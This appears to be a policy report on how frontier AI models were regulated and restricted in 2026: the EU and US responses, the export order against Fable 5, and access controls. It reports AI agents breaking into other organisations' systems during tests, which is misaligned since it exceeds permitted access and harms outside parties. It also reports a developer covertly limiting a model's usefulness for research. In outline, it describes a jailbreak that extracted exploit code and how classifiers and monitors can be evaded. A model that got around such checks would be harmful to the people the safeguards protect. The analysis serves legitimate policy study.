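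The Commission responded by using its new powers to request information from providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told the AI Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone out. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how customers use models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

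Virkkunen did not name the companies, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or be delayed until January. Officials wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had breached any organisation based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

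The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market or into service. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them.

There are two main replies. The weaker one is that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's systems is plainly in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, which is quite different from an accident. The stronger reply is that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

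If the model was already on sale in the EU, or went on sale later, the Commission can argue that the company's risk assessment should have covered what happened in testing. That argument is much harder to make about an experimental model that never left the company. If the lawyers' reading prevails, a developer could avoid the Act's duties for a dangerous model by keeping it in the laboratory, even though these agents did their damage there.

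SB 53 more clearly covers behaviour before release, because it applies from the moment a company starts training a frontier model and requires a large developer's framework to cover internal use. But no one is known to have died in the break-ins, and nothing suggests they caused $1 billion of damage, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably had no duty to report them to California unless the agents' behaviour met the narrow test for deceiving their developer. The state's attorney general could still sue a company for up to $1 million per violation if it had broken its own framework during the tests.

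### Fines and revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, according to the text reproduced by AGORA, which equals about eight minutes of that revenue. The $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals about 23 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of a year's revenue at the same rate would be about $2 billion, or eleven days of revenue.

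A fine of $1 million is too small to change many decisions by itself. Suppose the company could avoid a violation only by delaying a release for one day, and the delay would cost it 1% of that day's sales, or about $1.8 million. If the company cared only about money, it would release the model and pay the fine. Late amendments reduced SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

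The EU's maximum percentage is also an uncertain guide to what a developer would pay. The Act uses turnover in the preceding financial year, so the limit lags behind current revenue when a company is growing quickly. The Commission must also keep each fine proportionate, and it has not yet fined any developer under these rules. Its power to restrict a model could matter more, because a company shut out of the EU would lose all of its sales there while the order lasted.

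State fines can add up, since each late report or false statement may be a separate violation and the same conduct may break the law in several states. A violation may also cost a company more in lawsuits than in fines. New York and Illinois do not let private individuals sue under these laws, but people can still sue on existing legal grounds. A family suing for negligence could point out that the developer ignored its own published safety plan, which might persuade a jury.

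### Transparency first

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma. Legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators can later use that evidence to write stricter rules. Brookings also describes California's approach as a way to gather evidence for future regulation without halting the development of a valuable technology.

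Some of the report's contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the law. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives incident reports, and a member of the advisory group works at OpenAI. These moves don't affect whether the report's argument is sound, but developers do have reasons to prefer this kind of law.

Transparency requirements were also easier to pass than stricter rules. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills revived that idea. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled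 existing industry practice became law.

Critics object that disclosure requirements don't forbid anything. Under the state laws, a company could publish a framework that tolerates a high risk of catastrophe, follow it and release the model legally. If the framework became inconvenient, the company could weaken it and publish its reasons. Like consumer law, these laws punish broken promises, which also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. New York's requirement that frameworks describe the company's methods "in detail" may help a little, and the state's new office could demand more information, but neither sets a limit on risk.

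The objection applies less to the EU, where a provider must mitigate systemic risk regardless of what it has promised. EU officials still have to decide how much mitigation is enough, and they have hardly begun. CSIS calls the measures these laws share a minimum common denominator. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the summer's incidents showed that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

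Disclosure can still change behaviour without forbidding anything. Employees, journalists and customers can compare a company's conduct with its published plan, and a company that expects this may test more carefully. Disclosure also gives legislators a record to work from, provided that the right information reaches them. The state laws fall short of this aim. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi and others cite models' unauthorised access to outside databases as evidence that the risks have become real, yet such an incident would often fall below California's reporting threshold. The report recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

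Slow verification is another problem. California does not require an outside audit, and the first Illinois audits will come no earlier than 2028. Developers replace models so quickly that auditors may be checking paperwork for some that customers no longer use.

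## Can the US government stop a model that is already in use?

No federal statute expressly lets US officials order a frontier model off the market. In June 2026, the Commerce Department achieved the same result by imposing restrictions under export control law, which led Anthropic to switch off two models three days after releasing them. The department lifted the restrictions later that month. No court ruled on whether the restrictions were lawful, so officials could try this again.

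### A voluntary review

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing a similar order in May. The earlier version would have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), but the final order allows up to 30.

The section on frontier models in the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* covers only one danger, the models' ability to hack. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of this ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying and code-breaking service, determines which models qualify.

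The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer would ask officials whether a model it was still working on qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other "trusted partners", whom officials would help choose. The public would wait longer, since the partners would also get access first.

The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. Agencies cannot use that section as a basis for licensing, but they keep the powers Congress has already given them, which another clause expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

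### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied to users abroad, to foreigners in the United States without permanent residence and to Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed.

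Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone within hours. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the effect a global kill switch. That name slightly overstates the power, because Lutnick restricted access by foreigners, and a developer that verified every user's citizenship could have kept serving Americans at home.

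The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed sharply about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant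 asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

Anthropic later tried the exploit on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the claim is specific enough that rivals and security researchers could check it.

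The government has said less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House Committee on Foreign Affairs hearing in July, he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that such assessments were the job of another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have since tested the original and revised safeguards and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers think well of safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

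The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a letter of 26 June in which Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and to its own foreign employees. He could change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days, presumably because it was meant for the general public.

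On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

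Anthropic also changed the product by training a new safeguard classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised designated officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for government tests. No statute required these steps, and other developers did not have to match them.

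### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, it had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the first group to around 20 companies. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) write that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback.

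OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limited preview to a government request. OpenAI objected to making the practice permanent, arguing that it would keep the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI judged that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

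CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* reported on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company released the model to everyone two days later. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But the week before, Lutnick had written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

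The White House was probably right about the law in OpenAI's case, since the company called its cooperation voluntary. But OpenAI agreed to the request while a competitor's main product was offline on the government's orders. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A developer asked to cooperate in these circumstances has to consider what may happen if it refuses.

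By law, an American model still needs no approval before its release, but that poorly describes what happened in June and July. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was building "a backdoor licensing regime" out of powers it already had. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an informal licensing system without consistent rules.

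### The unpublished framework

OpenAI had accepted the preview partly because it expected a repeatable process to replace it. On 3 August a White House official said the framework required by the executive order was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and with the chip company Nvidia.

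Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies. Smaller AI labs were unhappy about this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A developer outside the meeting could not look up which models the framework covered or what the threshold was. Foreign governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

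The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director discussed the testing programme in late August but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Keeping the test itself secret is defensible. Developers could train a model to score below a published threshold, and a list of the hacking skills that worry the NSA might interest a foreign intelligence service. But the executive order requires secrecy only for this test. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish how long a review takes, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

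At the end of September the administration did publish an agreement with the industry, but it concerns how companies supervise themselves. Mascellino (2026) describes this White House Accord on Super Intelligence in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that frontier developers should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. They also agreed that companies should stop their models from hacking other systems in unintended ways. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

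### Is answering a prompt an export?

The Commerce Department's authority over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this Act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need a licence before they leave the country. It normally does so through published rules that apply to every exporter. It can act faster by privately sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports and takes effect at once.

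The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Kessler told Congress that the letters do not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The letter to Anthropic was unusual because it covered every foreign national in the world.

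Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other, a section of the 2018 Act, covers interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two House members from each party questioned the use of both provisions. They asked what evidence pointed to military intelligence use, and whether Lutnick had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government controls an emerging technology.

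Even if the department followed the right procedure, Anthropic needs a licence only if the export regulations cover the model and giving a person access to it counts as an export.

A model's weights meet the first condition most easily. The regulations cover software and "technology", which is roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A Biden administration rule put certain weights on the control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown believes Lutnick's letter may be the first attempt to control a model itself, rather than its weights or source code. Lutnick did not say which other items Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would help someone develop or use.

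The second condition is harder to meet. Sending controlled technology abroad is an export. Releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

Suppose a German engineer on a work visa works for Anthropic in San Francisco and can open the files that hold the model's weights. Giving the engineer this access is probably a release of the model. Suppose also that a French nurse at a Boston hospital, who is on a visa too, asks Fable 5 about a drug. The nurse receives an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. A programmer in Toronto who uses Fable 5 receives answers across a border, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. Lutnick's letter covered all three people, but only the restriction on the engineer has clear support in law.

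The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that treating the nurse's exchange as a release is a considerable stretch. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that merely potential access to technology is not a release because it reveals nothing. The programmer in Toronto has a similar argument, because the bureau's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls so long as the provider did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

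In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. The bill suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, though Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

The government's best reply is that a model's answer can be controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that a model might produce information necessary for a cyberattack tool that the regulations already cover. If Mythos 5 wrote working attack code for a foreign spy, Anthropic would plainly have released the code, whether or not the spy had received the model. But this argument would not justify stopping the model from answering the nurse's question about a drug. The government would also have to argue that only a complete ban is safe, because Anthropic's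 safeguards cannot reliably separate dangerous answers from the others. The legal dispute then depends heavily on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was.

The Harvard Law Review essay objects that Lutnick restricted the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers. It also treats answers a model has not yet given as only potential access, which the bureau has said is not a release.

Another argument for the government relies on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distilling its models. Enough access to a model could therefore give a foreign company much of what it would gain from the weights. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to the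 source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is less helpful to someone abroad, since sending object code out of the country is still an export. But because distillation takes so many questions, a limit on suspicious bulk use would address it without cutting off every foreign user.

Mayer Brown says that public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gives some support to the concern about foreign intelligence services, but that a worldwide licence requirement on this ground has no precedent. Anthropic might also have invoked an exclusion for software that its maker has already distributed widely, though this would probably be more useful to a company that had published its weights.

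Other laws do not fit much better. Under emergency sanctions law, the Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia, but that law exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau take a more conventional route by identifying the technical features that make a model dangerous and publishing a temporary control on all models that have them. This would take longer than sending a letter, but every developer could read the control.

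Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion was an Anthropic customer that had been building its products with Fable 5, and it employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because competitors would move ahead while the model was unavailable. In its complaint, Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 Act and that no existing export classification covered access to a model in the cloud.

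Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced the threat of arbitrary disruption. The government's argument that access is an export remains unresolved. A ruling may also be hard to get next time, because an order that lasts less than three weeks can do most of its commercial damage before a judge reaches the main legal question.

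### Speed and equal treatment

Officials sometimes have good reason to act before they finish an investigation, because they can restore access to a model after a mistaken shutdown but cannot undo a successful attack. If a jailbreak really gave anyone with a Fable 5 account access to Mythos 5's hacking abilities, criminals could attack hospitals and banks while the department was still collecting comments on a proposed rule. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a possible concern, attributed only to anonymous sources, that a group linked to China might exploit the jailbreak.

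A mistaken shutdown also harms people. Baran reports that more than 100 cybersecurity researchers protested that the ban was obstructing legitimate defensive work. Some flaws that defenders would have found during the weeks of the ban may have stayed open to attackers.

Urgency also justifies less as time passes. It may explain why Lutnick wrote on a Friday evening without giving Anthropic the details, but not why the department could not have given written reasons the following week, set a date for reviewing the order or told Anthropic what it had to fix. A statute could allow an immediate temporary order and require all three soon afterwards.

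Without such rules, it is also hard to settle the charge that the government treated Anthropic unequally. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February. After the export order, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, celebrated having "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building". Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

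The government may also have had legitimate reasons to treat Anthropic differently. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, so a jailbreak of a model with the same weights might justify a stronger response than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, but through a request made before launch. Anthropic received an order, with the threat of prosecution, after customers had started to depend on its product. The House members asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treated Anthropic more harshly because its model was more dangerous or because its relations with the administration were worse.

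Favouritism could affect customers too. When officials help choose the 20 companies that receive a new model first, those companies gain an advantage over their competitors. The competitors have no published criteria to meet and no known way to appeal.

Anthropic does not object to the government having this power. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay days before the letter arrived, arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment finds it unacceptably risky, with protections against political favouritism. Kessler expects the government to write more rules on releases but told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily improve national security.

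In July, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in the House. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the break-in at Hugging Face and identifies the model involved as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had not yet released. Officials had spent weeks deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6, but their restrictions did not apply to OpenAI's own tests.

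## How is access to a model restricted in practice?

Access to an AI model can range from fully closed to fully open, though early debates about release often treated a model as one or the other. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in stages over nine months, starting with the smallest version. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described "structured access", in which people use a model through an interface that its developer controls. In 2023 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face set out the options as a gradient. Toh and Jain summarise its levels as fully closed, staged release, hosted access, an API, downloadable weights and fully open. The developer loses some control with each step towards openness.

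Developers choose how to release a model, and by 2026 they were also deciding how much of its capability each customer could use. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but a member of the public and a vetted security company can get different answers to the same question. Some of the checks that cause this difference happen when a customer applies for access, and others happen on every request.

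### Identity and location

Anyone with an ordinary account can use most frontier models with standard safeguards. OpenAI requires more from users before it relaxes those safeguards. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Individual applicants must show government ID and pass "know your customer" screening, similar to a bank's, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also requires them to be adults, have a paid plan and own a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. It may ask organisations what security work they do and which of their accounts will use the programme, and buying a large contract does not guarantee approval.

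An ID check shows who opened an account, and a hardware key makes the account harder to steal, but neither shows what the person intends to do. OpenAI's rules restrict approved users to systems that they own or have permission to test, but a conversation with a model seldom proves that the user has permission.

Location is easier to check than nationality. A network address shows roughly where a connection comes from but not the user's citizenship, so Anthropic could not obey the June export order by blocking only foreign nationals. Developers can be stricter with a small group of organisations. OpenAI requires organisations to register their network addresses before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted security model, through the API. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to selected organisations in the United States.

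### Access tiers

Developers have disagreed about how many people should pass these checks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the two approaches. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI wanted objective criteria that software could increasingly apply. The comparison is not quite fair to Anthropic, because GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for its highest tier, was a variant of a model already on general sale, whereas Mythos Preview was a new model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

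OpenAI now has three levels of access, and it has become more selective at the top.

| Level | Who can get it | What the user gets | Advanced requests completed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with standard safeguards | 1.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models | 2.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
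| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, after stronger checks | Specialised security models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | 95.0% (GPT-5.6-Cyber) |

The percentages come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and show how often each model responded to advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. Blue access hardly raises the figure because it removes only the separate screening around GPT-5.6 Sol. The model itself is still trained to refuse such requests, so OpenAI trained another version to answer them. The test did not cover the everyday work OpenAI recommends Blue for, such as reviewing code or analysing malware, and Blue may help much more there.

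Anthropic instead uses the same weights at every access level and loosens the classifiers for vetted users, one subject at a time. In June, it planned to give approved biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the cybersecurity safeguards, so mistakenly approving someone would not also give them a hacking tool.

### Safeguard classifiers

According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 launched with safeguard classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

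Harmless and harmful work can look very similar. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. To handle doubtful cases, Anthropic adds a "safety margin" by setting the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. For Fable 5, it made this margin wider than in any earlier launch and blocked almost all biology questions. The company reasoned that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months.

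A wide margin is one cause of false alarms, but even a very accurate classifier will produce many of them if malicious requests are rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 innocent ones, so only about one blocked request in 500 would be malicious.

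The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks. A better solution is to check the flagged requests again with a slower, more accurate model. If the second model confirms 95% of the malicious requests it sees and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones, the system stops 94 attacks and about 1,000 innocent requests. False alarms fall by 98%, but the system misses six attacks a day instead of one. The slower model examines only about 50,000 requests, so this is much cheaper than running it on all 10 million.

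In Claude Opus 5, a probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The checks cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's own words, so a document that an agent opens can trigger them. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a fast classifier that scans every conversation and another that can pause an answer partway through while a reasoning model reviews it.

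These error rates would also change if people tried to fool the classifier. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

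After the export order, Anthropic proposed a severity score for jailbreaks, and it is developing the score with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much more a jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily people can find it. The jailbreak in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first criterion, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same things.

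### Rerouting to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse it or send it to a less capable model. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, though biologists would have encountered it far more often than novelists.

Rerouting makes false alarms less disruptive. Someone who asks about a blood test still gets a useful answer from Opus, so Anthropic can set a wider safety margin than if every false alarm ended in a refusal. But Fable 5.1 still scored lower than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by agents. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports scores of 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap of 5.1 percentage points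 to the safeguards. Some of it could be chance, but Anthropic itself says that the safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. paddo also notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The weaker model therefore needs good defences too, even if it can do less harm.

Rerouting is much harder to defend when the developer hides it. At launch, Anthropic had also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. It walked back this policy after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A researcher who doesn't know about a restriction won't know to switch to another model, and may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code or publish a result that understates what the model can do.

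### Rate limits, monitoring and revocation

A rate limit caps how much an account can use a model in a given period. Developers often set these limits to share out scarce computing power, but they also slow down anyone who needs a huge number of answers. Suppose, for illustration, that distilling a model takes 10 million answers and each account can get 1,000 a day. One account would take about 27 years to collect them, while 10,000 accounts could do it in a day. Rate limits therefore do little to prevent distillation if new accounts are easy to open.

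Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. With the error rates in the earlier example, an account that sends 100 malicious requests would produce about 99 flags, while an ordinary account that sends 100 innocent ones would produce one flag or none. Counting flags by account separates attackers from ordinary users much better than judging each request alone. It works less well for security professionals, because their honest work can regularly look like an attack. An identity check helps in these cases because a reviewer can see that the account belongs to a security company.

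Under OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6, suspicious behaviour can trigger an automated review of a user's other conversations. In some cases a person then reviews the account, and OpenAI may suspend or ban the user. A developer can also remove a level of access without closing the account. When OpenAI began requiring hardware keys for individuals in its security programme, it said those without one would return to standard access.

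Developers need records to look for patterns, but some business customers had agreements under which the developer kept none. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic that came through other companies' cloud services. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data and not to train models on it. Customers still objected, and in September Anthropic announced a system in which business customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. It also let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any data retention until the system was ready.

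This benefits customers with confidential data, such as banks and hospitals. But if one of the customer's own employees misuses the model, the investigation is left to the customer, which may have reasons not to be thorough.

### Resale, copying and open weights

All of these controls assume that the developer knows who is using the model. OpenAI forbids Daybreak members from reselling their access or passing it on to outsiders. If a member does so anyway, someone who never passed the identity check can use the model, and the developer's records will show the member's name instead. Hardware keys make casual account sharing harder, but they cannot show whom an approved user is working for.

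Distillation, which copies a model's abilities into another model, avoids the need for continued access. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that others can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5.1's defences by blocking a technique already described publicly. In September 2026, according to Timewell, three US agencies named six companies in a joint advisory, and China's foreign ministry called the accusations a smear. In July, Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had denied distilling.

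Classifiers offer some protection against distillation. If Fable 5 refuses to write attack code, its answers contain none for a distiller to train a copy on. But they do contain a great deal of skilled programming and reasoning, which could make the copy better at writing attacks after further training.

Anyone who downloads a model with open weights can skip every check described so far. Closed models can be tampered with too. Toh and Jain cite one experiment in which researchers used a developer's own customisation service to remove a closed model's protections. Unlike with open weights, though, the developer can detect this and cut off the customer. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor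 open-weight models and to act as they became more capable.

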